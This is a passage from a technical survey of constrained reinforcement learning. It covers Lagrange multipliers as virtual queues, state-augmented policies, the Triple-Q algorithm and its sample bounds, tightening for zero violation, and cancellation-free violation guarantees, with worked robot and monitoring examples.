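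Unbiased estimates are hard to obtain because each epoch starts where the previous one ended. An appendix to the paper replaces the assumption of unbiasedness with two others, that epochs are long enough to make the bias small and that the dual function meets a technical condition on how fast it grows away from its minimum. The guarantee on the requirements stays the same, but the reward gap grows by the bias that remains in the estimated Lagrangian.

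### The multiplier as a record of missed time

If a multiplier starts at zero and the floor at zero never takes effect, its updates add up to

λ_i = (η/T₀) × (steps due in region i − steps spent there)

The multiplier is thus a virtual queue, since it is a scaled record of the accumulated deficit. Here V = T₀/η. The floor at zero limits the credit an agent can build up by spending more time in a region than required.

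With T₀ = 10 and η = 0.5, the values in the paper's small experiment, V is 20 and the agent's behaviour is easy to work out by hand. (The calculation ignores the extra step needed to change regions, and assumes that the agent alternates when a multiplier is exactly 1.) At first both multipliers are low, so the agent alternates between R₀ and whichever region has the higher multiplier. An epoch of this lowers that region's multiplier by 1/12 and raises the other by 1/6, so both gradually rise. After 20 epochs the agent enters a loop of six:

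| λ₁ | λ₂ | Behaviour | Steps in R₀ | Steps in R₁ | Steps in R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.83 | alternate R₀ and R₁ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | alternate R₀ and R₂ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 0.92 | alternate R₀ and R₁ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 1.08 | stay in R₂ | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.08 | 0.75 | stay in R₁ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | alternate R₀ and R₂ | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent spends 20 of the 60 steps in each state, which is optimal, although every policy in the loop neglects one region entirely. It doesn't need to randomize, because the multipliers provide the memory that a fixed policy lacks. The agent never makes up the time it missed in the first 200 steps, when it spent only a quarter of its time in each region. After that, it stays between 13 and 22 steps behind in each region, which is a smaller version of the early violations in the previous section.

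The agent can also use this record when it plans. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds the accumulated violation to the state and penalizes it. The penalty is zero for a surplus, quadratic for moderate violations and linear for large ones. Each step's reward falls by the increase in the penalty, so the penalty's slope acts as a multiplier that grows with the violation up to a cap. The reward function on this larger state stays fixed, whereas in a primal-dual method it changes whenever the multiplier does, which complicates the analysis. For a broad class of problems with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities, Yu and colleagues prove that regret and total violation over T steps both grow at most like √T, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier computationally efficient algorithms for the same class had bounds of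 order T^(2/3). The new algorithm has to know the size of the Slater margin in advance.

### Policy switching in experiments

In the small experiment, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the trained agent for 1,000 rollouts of ten steps each. In R₁, the agent either always left or always stayed, depending on the multipliers. In rollout 989, λ₁ rose above 1 and the agent switched from leaving to staying. None of the policies it used met the requirements by itself, but over all the rollouts it spent an average of one third of its time in R₁.

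They also ran an ordinary primal-dual method for 400,000 rollouts. It showed the same switching and met the requirement on average, but it switched only after a long delay. The multiplier passed 1 near rollout 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about rollout 390,000, because the agent had to relearn how to behave at the new multipliers. An agent that spent no time in R₁ during that delay of about 80,000 steps would fall about 27,000 steps further behind the requirement.

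The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of training for all multipliers in advance, because the primal-dual run used a step size of 0.0025 instead of 0.5. Even without any delay in learning, its multiplier would reach 1 only after a deficit of 4,000 steps instead of 20. The primal-dual method also meets the requirement on average if it keeps running, and the state-augmented agent is itself a Lagrangian method, so the task is evidence against freezing the multipliers or the policy, not against Lagrangian methods in general.

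In a larger task, the agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, the researchers ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps, updating the multipliers at every step. All 100 runs met all four requirements, and the average times were well above the minimums, even though the theorem requires a policy's long-run average, which a single step estimates poorly. However, the requirements took up only half the agent's time and it had no other reward to earn, so the experiment did not test whether it could meet them without giving up much reward.

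Later work uses the same switching to coordinate groups. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024), several agents exchange multipliers over a communication network, and the oscillating multipliers make the agents alternate between tasks. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the approach to 1,000 agents that share the capacity of a simulated power grid. Agents that shared multipliers with their neighbours met both the capacity limit and the demand, while agents that did not share them stayed within capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely. The approach assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, and its constraints apply only to long-run averages.

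### Averaging policies or solving for a random one

An operator can build a single fixed policy from the six policies in the loop, but the result depends on how they are averaged. The usual mixture draws one of the six at random. It spends a third of the time in each state in expectation, but every possible draw leaves one region unvisited. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) describes an optimal policy that can have the same problem. It makes a single random choice at the start, so its limits hold in expectation but not necessarily in each run.

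Another method averages the six policies' action probabilities. Only one of the six stays in R₁, so the averaged policy stays there with probability 1/6, and likewise in R₂. It spends 45% of its time at R₀ and only 27% in each region, which violates both requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that actions drawn from an average policy have the same long-run properties as the switching agent, but this is not true of an average over action probabilities. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) explains that this is because long-run reward and cost are generally not linear in the policy. They are linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, so one should average those frequencies instead. In the loop, the agent stays after 10 of its 20 steps in R₁ and leaves after the other 10, so averaging the frequencies gives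 each choice a probability of 1/2, which recovers the fair coin.

This is harder with neural networks. Moskovitz and colleagues note that averaging the networks' parameters does not work, and storing every policy from training takes a lot of memory.

If the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a linear program can find the visit frequencies. The fair coin is one of its solutions for the monitoring task. For one problem with a single limit, *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) proves that an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions that are equally good at the optimal multiplier.

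A small bonus for randomness also breaks the tie. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bonus to make the best policy unique for any fixed multipliers. In the monitoring task at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, that policy would be the fair coin. Fixed multipliers therefore fail in this task only if the reward contains nothing else that separates the policies.

A fixed random policy still keeps no record of its past. With the fair coin, the number of steps the agent spends in R₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.72√T after T steps, or 72 steps after 10,000 and 720 after a million. The share of time it spends there converges to one third, but its deficit in steps can grow without bound. The agent with running multipliers never falls more than about 22 steps behind.

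### When conditions change after training

Developers often discard the multiplier when training ends, as they usually do with language models. Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026), in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, measured how much this worsens results in a simulated mobile network. One program saves energy by switching off radio cells, and another balances the load between the remaining ones. The limit applies to the average share of users with degraded service. The energy-saving program receives a multiplier as an input, and the researchers either fixed it at the value that training had assigned to the target or kept updating it from measurements. The neural networks' weights were the same in both cases.

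Under the training conditions, the fixed multiplier kept degradation within half a percentage point of the target in 6 of 15 cases, and the running multiplier did so in all 15. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, the fixed multiplier succeeded in 6 of 20 pairs and the running multiplier in all 20. The fixed multipliers failed here because they were badly calibrated, not because several policies tied. With a limit of 5%, three of the 20 pairs still exceeded it under the running multiplier, by at most 0.07 percentage points. Setting the target at 4.8% brought all 20 within the limit.

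Most of this benefit comes from the feedback. In another version, the program received the service target as an input instead of a multiplier. When the researchers used measurements to correct that input, 14 of 15 and 20 of 20 cases came close enough to the target.

A fixed multiplier can also make a system too cautious. With half or three quarters of the usual number of users, it kept degradation below 1.6%, although 5% was acceptable. It saved 42% of energy with half the users and 35% with three quarters, while the running multiplier saved 47% and 41%.

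With 25% more users than in training, no available method could meet the limit, even with every cell switched on. Degradation was 15.8% with the fixed multiplier and 10.7% with the running one, which had already reached its upper bound in training. A simple rule that stops switching off cells when traffic is heavy did better than both, at 9.2%.

Ko and colleagues also prove an exact formula for the average error over any period, which holds however the environment behaves. As long as the multiplier stays within its bounds, the error shrinks in proportion as the period gets longer. But adaptation can be slow. After the number of users changed, the system typically took 18 to 19 traffic cycles to return to its target, which is almost three weeks if each cycle stands for a day.

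## Triple-Q: a virtual queue in an unknown environment

The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that the agent already has the best policy for every value of the multipliers. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such policy, and must learn what its actions lead to while the multipliers keep changing its objective. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, present an algorithm for this situation called Triple-Q. They prove that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K and that its total violation is zero or less once K is large enough. (The total is a net figure, in which caution in some episodes makes up for violations in others.)

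Triple-Q is model-free, meaning the agent estimates how good each action is without estimating transition probabilities. It also needs no simulator, so the agent learns only from its own episodes.

### Two tables and a queue

The agent learns over K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the expected total utility of an episode must be at least ρ. A designer can express a cost limit in this form by defining utility as one minus cost, so that a limit of b on expected cost per episode becomes a minimum utility of ρ = H − b.

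The agent keeps three things, which give the algorithm its name:

- Q_h(x, a), an estimate of the reward from step h to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a in state x. Reinforcement learning calls this a Q-function.
- C_h(x, a), the same estimate for utility.
- Z, the virtual queue. (It was Q in earlier sections, but that letter now stands for the reward table.)

In state x at step h, the agent takes the action that maximises

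Q_h(x, a) + (Z/η)·C_h(x, a)

The constant η is another name for the penalty weight V, so Z/η is the multiplier. The two tables account for an action's effects later in the episode, while basic drift-plus-penalty uses only figures for the current slot.

After each step the agent corrects the table entries for the state and action it has just left. For reward, the correction is

new Q_h(x, a) = (1 − α_t)·Q_h(x, a) + α_t·[reward + Q_{h+1}(x′, a′) + b_t]

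where x′ and a′ are the next state and action, and t counts the visits to this entry. The learning rate α_t falls as t grows. The utility table follows the same rule, with utility in place of reward.

The exploration bonus b_t shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t. It raises the estimated reward and utility of rarely tried actions above what the agent's experience supports, so the agent tries them and learns how good they are. Without it, an agent whose first trip by the back streets happened to go badly might never take them again.

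The queue changes much less often. The agent divides the K episodes into frames of K^0.6 episodes and updates Z only at the end of each frame:

new Z = max[Z + ρ + ε − (average of C₁ over the frame), 0]

Here C₁ is the table's predicted utility at the first step of each episode, so the queue records predicted shortfalls, not observed ones. The tightening ε makes the agent aim for a utility of ρ + ε instead of ρ. With K = 100,000, there are 100 frames of 1,000 episodes each, and η = K^0.2 = 10.

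While Z stays the same, the agent has a single fixed objective, reward plus Z/η times utility, and can learn it as in ordinary reinforcement learning. When Z changes, the agent's choices change, and estimates from the old frame may be too low for the new objective. In the published version, *Triple-Q* (2022), the agent therefore resets every entry of both tables to H, the highest possible value, at the start of each frame. (In the 2021 version, it resets only the visit counts and adds a further bonus.) This reset makes the estimates optimistic again but discards what the agent has learned.

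The algorithm requires only H, S, A and K. The designer does not need to know the slack δ in the Slater condition, although δ determines when the guarantee begins.

### Why the regret is of order K^0.8

The theorem bounds the regret by order H⁴√(SA)·K^0.8/δ, up to logarithmic factors. The proof splits the regret into the loss from tightening the constraint, the errors in the tables, and a remainder that the drift argument bounds.

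The cost of tightening is at most Hε/δ per episode. To see why, let the agent follow the optimal policy in most episodes, and in a share ε/δ of them follow the policy with slack δ. Its expected utility is then at least

(1 − ε/δ)·ρ + (ε/δ)·(ρ + δ) = ρ + ε

so the mixture meets the tightened limit. It gives up reward only in that share of episodes, and at most H in each. For the delivery robot with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the share is one fifth. The robot then delivers 8.8 parcels per shift instead of 9.

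In reinforcement learning without constraints, bonuses of this kind ensure that the reward table never underestimates the best policy's value, so regret cannot exceed the amount by which the table overestimates the agent's actual reward. This guarantee fails for Triple-Q because the agent does not choose actions by reward alone. Wei, Liu and Ying prove that, with high probability, the combination Q + (Z/η)·C never underestimates the same combination for the best policy under the tightened limit.

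The proof bounds the remaining term, which involves Z, using the Lyapunov function ½Z². The argument is the same as for the radio network, with frames in place of slots, and gives a bound of K(H⁴ι + ε²)/η, where ι is a logarithmic factor. This is the same B/V gap, summed over K episodes.

The exponent 0.8 comes from balancing these terms. A larger η would shrink the drift term but let the queue grow longer, which allows more violation. Longer frames would leave more time to learn between resets, but the queue would respond more slowly. With η = K^0.2 and frames of K^0.6 episodes, all the main terms are of order K^0.8.

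### How the total violation reaches zero

Adding up the queue updates, as in the radio network, gives

total shortfall in utility ≤ K^0.6·E[Z at the end] + (errors in the utility table) − Kε

The drift argument shows that the expected queue stays below a bound of order η/δ, so the first term is of order K^0.8/δ. The table errors are also of order K^0.8. Wei, Liu and Ying choose

ε = 8√(SAH⁶ι³)/K^0.2

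which makes Kε another term of order K^0.8, but with a constant large enough to outweigh the other two. The right side is then negative for large K.

They also prove that the total is at most zero with a probability that approaches 1 as K grows. That total adds up the expected utilities of the policies the agent used, given where each episode started, rather than the utilities it received, so a single episode can still go badly. Wei, Liu and Ying (2022) extend the approach to average reward over an unlimited horizon, where the agent runs without a break between episodes. Their guarantee also requires a sufficiently long run.

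### When the guarantee begins

The theorem requires

K ≥ [16√(SAH⁶ι³)/δ]⁵, where ι = 128·log(√(2SAH)·K)

This ensures that ε is at most δ/2, so that some policy can meet the tightened limit. Because ι depends on K, the condition has to be solved by trial and error. For a very small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.1, this gives ι ≈ 18,700 and K ≈ 1.2 × 10⁶² episodes. A computer that simulated a trillion episodes per second would need more than 10⁴² years to run that many.

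Zero violation also requires K ≥ e^(1/δ). With δ = 0.1 this is about 22,000 episodes, but with δ = 0.005 it is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ and becomes the stricter of the two conditions.

The reward guarantee is also weak at first. At the smallest K that satisfies the main condition, the leading term of the regret bound is 13H/16 per episode, regardless of S, A and δ. In the example, this means the agent could lose 8.1 of a possible 10 units of reward per episode. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 10⁷² episodes.

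The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Triple-Q may still stay within its limit in shorter runs. The condition does give practitioners some idea of what makes the problem hard. Apart from the logarithmic factor, halving the slack multiplies the required K by 32, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by about 33,000. These figures come from an upper bound, so the K needed in practice may grow more slowly.

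The theorem does not help set ε for a run of realistic length. For the same small problem and 20,000 episodes, the formula gives an ε of about 490 million, but the utility of an episode cannot exceed 10. Anyone who uses Triple-Q must therefore choose a much smaller ε by experiment, and the theorem does not cover that choice.

Loose constants are not the only reason for the enormous numbers. Suppose that the delivery robot knows the average deliveries and collisions of both routes exactly, so that it has nothing to learn, but follows Triple-Q's schedule for the queue. It stays in the market until Z/η reaches 10, and from then on Z remains near 10·K^0.2. Its total excess of collisions after K shifts is about

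K^0.6·Z − Kε ≈ 10·K^0.8 − Kε

With ε = δ/2 = 0.05, this falls to zero only at K = 200⁵, or 320 billion shifts. The robot would spend roughly the first 46 billion in the market. Much of the delay therefore comes from the long frames and large η that the proof requires to give the agent time to learn.

### Experiments with Triple-Q

Wei, Liu and Ying first tested Triple-Q with a cost limit of 6 in a grid world, a simulated board where an agent moves between squares. Triple-Q learned a good policy within the limit in about 20,000 episodes. They did not run another algorithm on this task, so the result shows that Triple-Q can work at ordinary scale, but not that it works better than a Lagrangian method.

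A version of Triple-Q for continuous states and actions replaces the two tables with neural networks. On a simulated robot task, it needed about 0.45 million training steps, against 4.5 million for WCSAC, a safe learning method that can limit the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. The paper also compares it with two other safety methods on simpler control tasks. None of the baselines is a version of Triple-Q with an ordinary multiplier or without tightening, so the tenfold reduction in training steps could come from any of the many differences between Triple-Q and WCSAC.

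Triple-Q produces K policies rather than a single finished one, and its average guarantee applies to the mixture of all K. As a less resource-intensive heuristic, Wei, Liu and Ying suggest freezing the two tables after training and continuing to update the queue, with frames of √K episodes, so that the agent can keep switching between policies as in the monitoring task. They report that this worked well in their experiments.

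Two of Triple-Q's designers later worked on PRI, an algorithm that does end with one policy (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2024, *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*). PRI relies on the fact that a problem with N constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most N combinations of state and step. It first uses short runs of Triple-Q to rule out unnecessary actions. It then estimates how often to use each of the few deterministic policies that remain, and combines them into one random policy.

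Triple-Q and PRI both kept their total violation below zero in two experiments, but Triple-Q lost far more reward. In an artificial task with a required utility of 2 and an optimal reward of 1.573, regret after 8 million episodes was 1.57 million for Triple-Q (about 12% of the optimal reward) and 68,900 for PRI (about 0.5%). Triple-Q averaged a utility of about 2.05 per episode and PRI about 2.01. In a grid world, regret was 3.19 million for Triple-Q and 169,000 for PRI. Triple-Q thus satisfied the limits after millions of episodes instead of 10⁶², but it was more conservative than the tasks required.

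### Zero violation without a queue

Triple-Q combines a virtual queue with tightening, so its guarantee alone does not show which of the two removes the violation. The bound on the total shortfall suggests that tightening does, because setting ε = 0 removes the term −Kε and leaves a positive bound of order K^0.8.

Conservative drift-plus-penalty allows a cleaner comparison because it keeps the queue while the tightening varies. Kim and Lee (2023), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, study a problem without states, in which the learner chooses a point from a convex set in each of T rounds and then observes that round's loss and constraint. The losses can change arbitrarily, while the constraints come from a fixed distribution. The original drift-plus-penalty algorithm has regret and total violation of order √T.

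Kim and Lee add C/√t to the queue in round t, which amounts to tightening the limit by that much. Over T rounds the additions total about 2C√T, which lowers the bound on total violation by order C√T and raises the regret bound by a similar amount. If C and T are large enough, the expected total violation is at most zero, while regret remains of order √T. They also let V grow as √t, so the designer does not need to know T in advance.

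The test problem was to divide power among 15 locations to process incoming jobs, using about 15,000 five-minute electricity prices from New York. Raising C from 0 to 50 reduced the violation and increased the regret. Even with C = 0, the new version had less violation than the original. A likely reason is that V grows over time, since a small V at the start lets the queue take effect sooner.

A Lagrangian method can reach zero violation in the same way. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), Bai, Bedi and colleagues use ordinary multipliers and tighten every limit by an amount κ of order 1/√T, where T is the number of samples. They prove that the resulting policy comes within any chosen error of the best reward and has zero expected violation. With κ = 0, the same method may exceed the limits by up to that error.

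Bai and colleagues also compared the two settings in a simulated service system, where the agent controls how fast customers arrive and how fast a server deals with them. Across 200 runs of 100,000 iterations each, tightening kept both constraints strictly satisfied on average, and the reward was similar with and without it.

Bai and colleagues' method needs far fewer samples than Triple-Q. For an error of ε in reward (not the ε of Triple-Q's tightening), the number grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁵, so an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10⁴ samples instead of 10¹⁰, before constants. But they assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, which removes the problem of exploration. Their guarantee covers the final policy, not the agent's behavior while it learns. They also use the size of the slack to cap the multipliers, which Triple-Q does not require.

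PRI reaches zero violation without a queue or a multiplier in its two longest phases. It tightens the limit by log²K/√K, which more than offsets a violation of order √K·log K. For problems in which every wrong set of actions reduces reward or utility by at least a fixed amount, Zhou and colleagues prove regret of order √K and zero total violation for large K. They also show that no algorithm can do much better on all such problems, because either regret or violation must be of order √K on some of them. They note that any model-free algorithm whose regret and violation grow more slowly than K could replace Triple-Q in the first phase.

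### What drift analysis contributes

Research on large state spaces shows the opposite case, a drift argument without tightening. In a linear CMDP, d features describe each state-action pair, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features, so the agent can learn about states it has never visited. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that regret and violation can both grow more slowly than K in this setting. Their algorithm caps the multiplier at 2H/δ, so the designer must know δ or a lower bound on it.

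This approach fails if the losses can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. In *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) replace the cap with a small deduction from the multiplier in every episode. They also mix a little random behaviour into the policy at regular intervals. They use a drift argument to show that the multiplier stays at most of order H²/δ, although the algorithm never uses δ. Because the multiplier accumulates the estimated excess cost, this bound also limits the violation.

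Regret and total violation are both of order K^(3/4), so the guarantee allows some violation even for very large K. The deduction slightly weakens safety by making the multiplier a little smaller than the recorded excess cost would justify. In a simulated job-scheduling task with 10 runs of 100,000 episodes, Yu and colleagues found that total violation rose quickly at first and later returned to zero. They cite one algorithm, by Kitamura and colleagues (2025), that provably achieves zero violation in linear CMDPs with fixed losses but must start with a safe policy.

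The table gives each method's average loss of reward and average violation per round, episode or sample. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and "zero" applies only to sufficiently long runs.

| Method | Sets the price of violations | Tightening | Reward lost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original drift-plus-penalty, no states | Queue | None | 1/√T | 1/√T |
| Conservative drift-plus-penalty, no states | Queue | C/√t | 1/√T | Zero |
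| Triple-Q | Queue | K^(−0.2) | K^(−0.2) | Zero |
| Primal-dual with a simulator | Multiplier | None | 1/√T | 1/√T |
| Primal-dual with a simulator | Multiplier | 1/√T | 1/√T | Zero |
| PRI | Neither, after a short first phase | 1/√K | 1/√K | Zero |
| Linear CMDP with changing losses | Multiplier | None | K^(−1/4) | K^(−1/4) |

Only the methods that tighten their limit reach zero violation, so tightening is what removes the violation, whether a method uses a queue or a multiplier. The queue helps by keeping the violation growing more slowly than K, so that a tightening that shrinks towards zero is enough to cancel it. If the violation grew in proportion to K, the agent would have to stay well inside its limit forever. A Lagrangian method with a comparable bound on its violation can help in the same way. Drift analysis provides a way to prove such a bound, for a multiplier or a queue, when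 the designer does not know the slack.

Tightening the constraint requires slack. If the delivery robot's limit were 0.1 collisions per shift, the back streets would only just meet it. A single shift through the market would add 0.4 expected collisions to the total excess, and the robot could not offset them later, however cautious it was. If it had to try the market to learn how risky the market was, it could never bring its total violation back to zero, whether it used a queue or a multiplier.

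## Counting violations that later caution cannot cancel

Triple-Q's total violation of zero is a net figure. If an agent exceeds its limit by 1 in ten episodes and stays 1 below it in ten others, its net violation is zero, but the excesses alone add up to ten. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation. It is harmless for a fuel budget, because fuel saved in one week offsets fuel wasted in another, but with drug doses, the harm from overdoses adds up and later low doses do not undo it.

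For K episodes with policies π₁ to π_K, the two ways of counting are:

net violation = [C(π₁) − b] + … + [C(π_K) − b]

positive violation = max[C(π₁) − b, 0] + … + max[C(π_K) − b, 0]

A virtual queue lets later caution cancel earlier violations because every cautious episode shortens the queue. The delivery robot, for instance, can plan 1,000 shifts in several ways that all average 0.2 collisions. The table assumes the robot's queue records expected collisions.

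| Plan | Net violation | Longest queue | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a weighted coin before each shift, market with probability 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market every fourth shift | 0 | 0.3 | 75 |
| 250 market shifts, then 750 by the back streets | 0 | 75 | 75 |

*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) shows that the queue's maximum length equals the largest net violation over any run of consecutive rounds. A short queue therefore rules out the third plan but not the second, which exceeds the limit in every fourth shift forever.

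C(π) averages over the policy's own coin tosses, so the first plan has no positive violation even though its market shifts are as dangerous as those in the other two. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) explains that researchers count this way because, if they counted actual costs, even the optimal policy's violation would grow in proportion to time. If the robot has at most one collision per shift, its best policy has a collision in 20% of shifts and exceeds the limit by 0.8 each time, which adds up to 160 over 1,000 shifts. Cancellation-free guarantees therefore cover the choice of policy in each episode, and protecting an individual run requires methods that enforce limits during that run.

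### The question that Efroni and colleagues left open

In 2020 Efroni and colleagues analysed two families of learning algorithms for CMDPs. In the first, the agent considers every environment that fits its data and uses linear programming to find the policy that would do best within the limits in the most favourable of those environments. The positive violation of this family is of order √K. For the second family, the Lagrangian methods, they could bound only the net violation and left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

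The obstacle lay in how the methods behave as well as in the proofs. The robot's cycle of one round in the market and three in the back streets adds 0.3 to the positive violation every four rounds, so the total grows in proportion to K. The question mattered in practice because linear programs take a lot of computation when there are many states and actions, and most safe reinforcement learning with neural networks uses Lagrangian methods.

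### A price that rises with the violation

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a first answer with an algorithm called OptAug-CMDP. It uses the augmented Lagrangian, in which the policy maximises

R(π) − (1/2η) · max[λ + η(C(π) − b), 0]²

and the multiplier then becomes max[λ + η(C(π) − b), 0]. The same expression is also the price of one more unit of cost, so the price rises within the episode as the policy's cost rises.

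The robot example shows how this stops the oscillation. The robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 100 and chooses its probability of taking the market. Market shifts bring 10 extra parcels per extra collision, so it raises the probability until the penalty per extra collision reaches 10. This happens at a probability of 1/2, which exceeds the collision limit by 0.1, and the multiplier then becomes 10. In the next shift, the penalty per extra collision is already 10 at the limit, so the robot chooses a probability of 1/4 and stays there. Its positive violations total 0.1. Under the ordinary Lagrangian, every probability was equally good at a multiplier of 10.

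This robot knows the averages for both routes. For an agent that has to learn them, Müller and colleagues prove that positive regret and positive violation are both of order √K, the same rate as for linear programming. The guarantee has two costs:

- The designer must supply a policy that satisfies every limit with room to spare, and must know at least a lower bound on the slack δ. The agent follows this policy at first to improve its estimates, for a number of episodes that grows as 1/δ² when the slack is small. For a racing car, the policy could be to drive very slowly and stay well inside the track.
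- The squared term means that choosing a policy is no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm solves it through a series of ordinary ones. With the settings in the proof, the bound on their number in episode k grows as k⁵, which is already 10¹⁰ in episode 100, before constants.

### Damping the oscillation

A year later, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, found a method without the expensive inner problem or the safe starting policy. It changes the standard primal-dual method in two ways. The policy earns a bonus for randomness, with weight τ, and the multiplier loses a small fraction of its value in every episode:

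new λ = (1 − ητ)λ + η(C(π) − b), kept between 0 and λ_max

In the standard method, the policy and the multiplier keep oscillating around the solution. The two changes damp these oscillations, so the last iterate converges. Müller and colleagues were the first to prove this convergence for a primal-dual method in CMDPs with any number of constraints.

The method settles slightly outside the limit, where the multiplier's loss balances its gain, so that C(π) − b = τλ. With τ = 0.001, the robot settles at a multiplier of about 10 and exceeds its limit by about 0.01. A smaller τ reduces this excess but weakens the damping, and this trade-off makes the guaranteed rates slow. Even if the algorithm knows the exact value of every policy it tries, it needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ steps to come within ε of the best reward and the limits. For a learning agent, positive regret and positive violation are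 of order K^0.93. The theorem's step size and cap λ_max also depend on the slack.

A bound of K^0.93 on positive violation means that at most K^0.93/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. The share of such episodes therefore tends to zero, which no bound on net violation can ensure, but it shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing that at most 1% of episodes exceed the limit by 0.1 or more takes a million episodes with a bound of √K and about 10⁴³ with K^0.93. Tightening the limit slightly makes most episodes strictly safe, but making all of them safe is impossible without further assumptions, because the agent cannot learn that an action is dangerous before anyone has tried it.

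Müller and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which high reward tended to go with low safety. They tried six settings for each algorithm and reported the best, averaged over five runs. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the limit for as long as it ran, and larger step sizes made its oscillations faster but not smaller. The damped method settled down and had less positive violation. The standard method did better on net regret, so that measure alone would have hidden its continuing violations. Müller and colleagues chose the damped method's settings by experiment because the theorem's settings would have taken many episodes to show any benefit. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the damping mechanism than for the theorem's bound.

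Other researchers have since improved the rates. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a primal-dual algorithm with positive regret and positive violation of order √T over T episodes. Its multiplier is zero if the policy meets the limit under an optimistic estimate, and a fixed high value otherwise. In 2026, Lu and colleagues proved stronger last-iterate guarantees for a damped method and extended them to problems with linear function approximation.

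In CMDPs, Lagrangian methods have a stronger guarantee than Triple-Q against violations that later caution cannot cancel. The guarantee comes from changing how the multiplier responds to violations, and a designer could make similar changes to a queue.

### What no agent can achieve against an adversary

Researchers have proved guarantees for queue methods in which later caution cannot offset earlier violations. These results are for online convex optimisation, the stateless setting that Kim and Lee used for conservative drift-plus-penalty. An adversary may choose both the constraints and the cost functions in this setting, so past rounds may not help predict future ones.

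*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) showed that this severely restricts what any learner can achieve. In its example, the agent chooses between two actions, here called bold and cautious, while the environment is either calm or rough. The agent's long-run average cost must not exceed its limit.

| Action | Calm round | Rough round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Earns 1, cost 1 below the limit | Earns 1, cost 1 above the limit |
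| Cautious | Earns 0, cost 1 below the limit | Loses 1, cost 1 below the limit |

If at most half of the rounds are rough, an agent that is always bold earns 1 per round and meets the limit on average. A natural goal is to do as well as the best fixed policy that, in hindsight, would have met the limit on average.

An adversary can prevent this. It keeps the environment rough until the agent has been bold in at most 3/4 of all rounds so far. If the agent never becomes that cautious, its average cost stays at least 0.5 above the limit. Once the agent is that cautious, the adversary makes the environment calm for equally many rounds. Half of all rounds have then been rough, so being bold in every round would have been allowed and earned 1 per round. But the agent has been bold in at most 7/8 of the rounds, so it has earned at most 7/8 per round. It had to be cautious because it could not know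 that calm rounds would follow. The adversary then repeats the process.

Mannor and colleagues also found the highest goal that an agent can always reach when there is a single constraint. In this example, that goal is 1/2 per round instead of 1 when half the rounds are rough.

Most later work uses a lower benchmark, the best fixed choice that meets the constraint in every round. In the example, this choice is to be bold with probability 1/2, which puts the expected cost in a rough round exactly at the limit. With half the rounds rough, it earns 1/4 per round. Low regret against this benchmark is a much weaker claim about performance, but it allows a stronger claim about safety because the benchmark never relies on cancellation. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a compromise in which the benchmark must meet its budget over every window of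 K rounds.

### A counter that never falls

Sinha and Vaze use the benchmark that meets the constraint in every round. They write the constraint in round t as g_t(x) ≤ 0 and record only the excesses:

Q(t) = Q(t−1) + max[g_t(x_t), 0]

This counter equals the positive violation so far, and caution never reduces it. After each round, the algorithm takes one gradient step to reduce the combined cost

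f_t(x) + λe^(λQ(t)) · max[g_t(x), 0], with λ = 1/(2√T)

where f_t is the round's cost function and T is the number of rounds. The price of a violation is the slope of an exponential Lyapunov function, e^(λQ) − 1, instead of the usual quadratic one.

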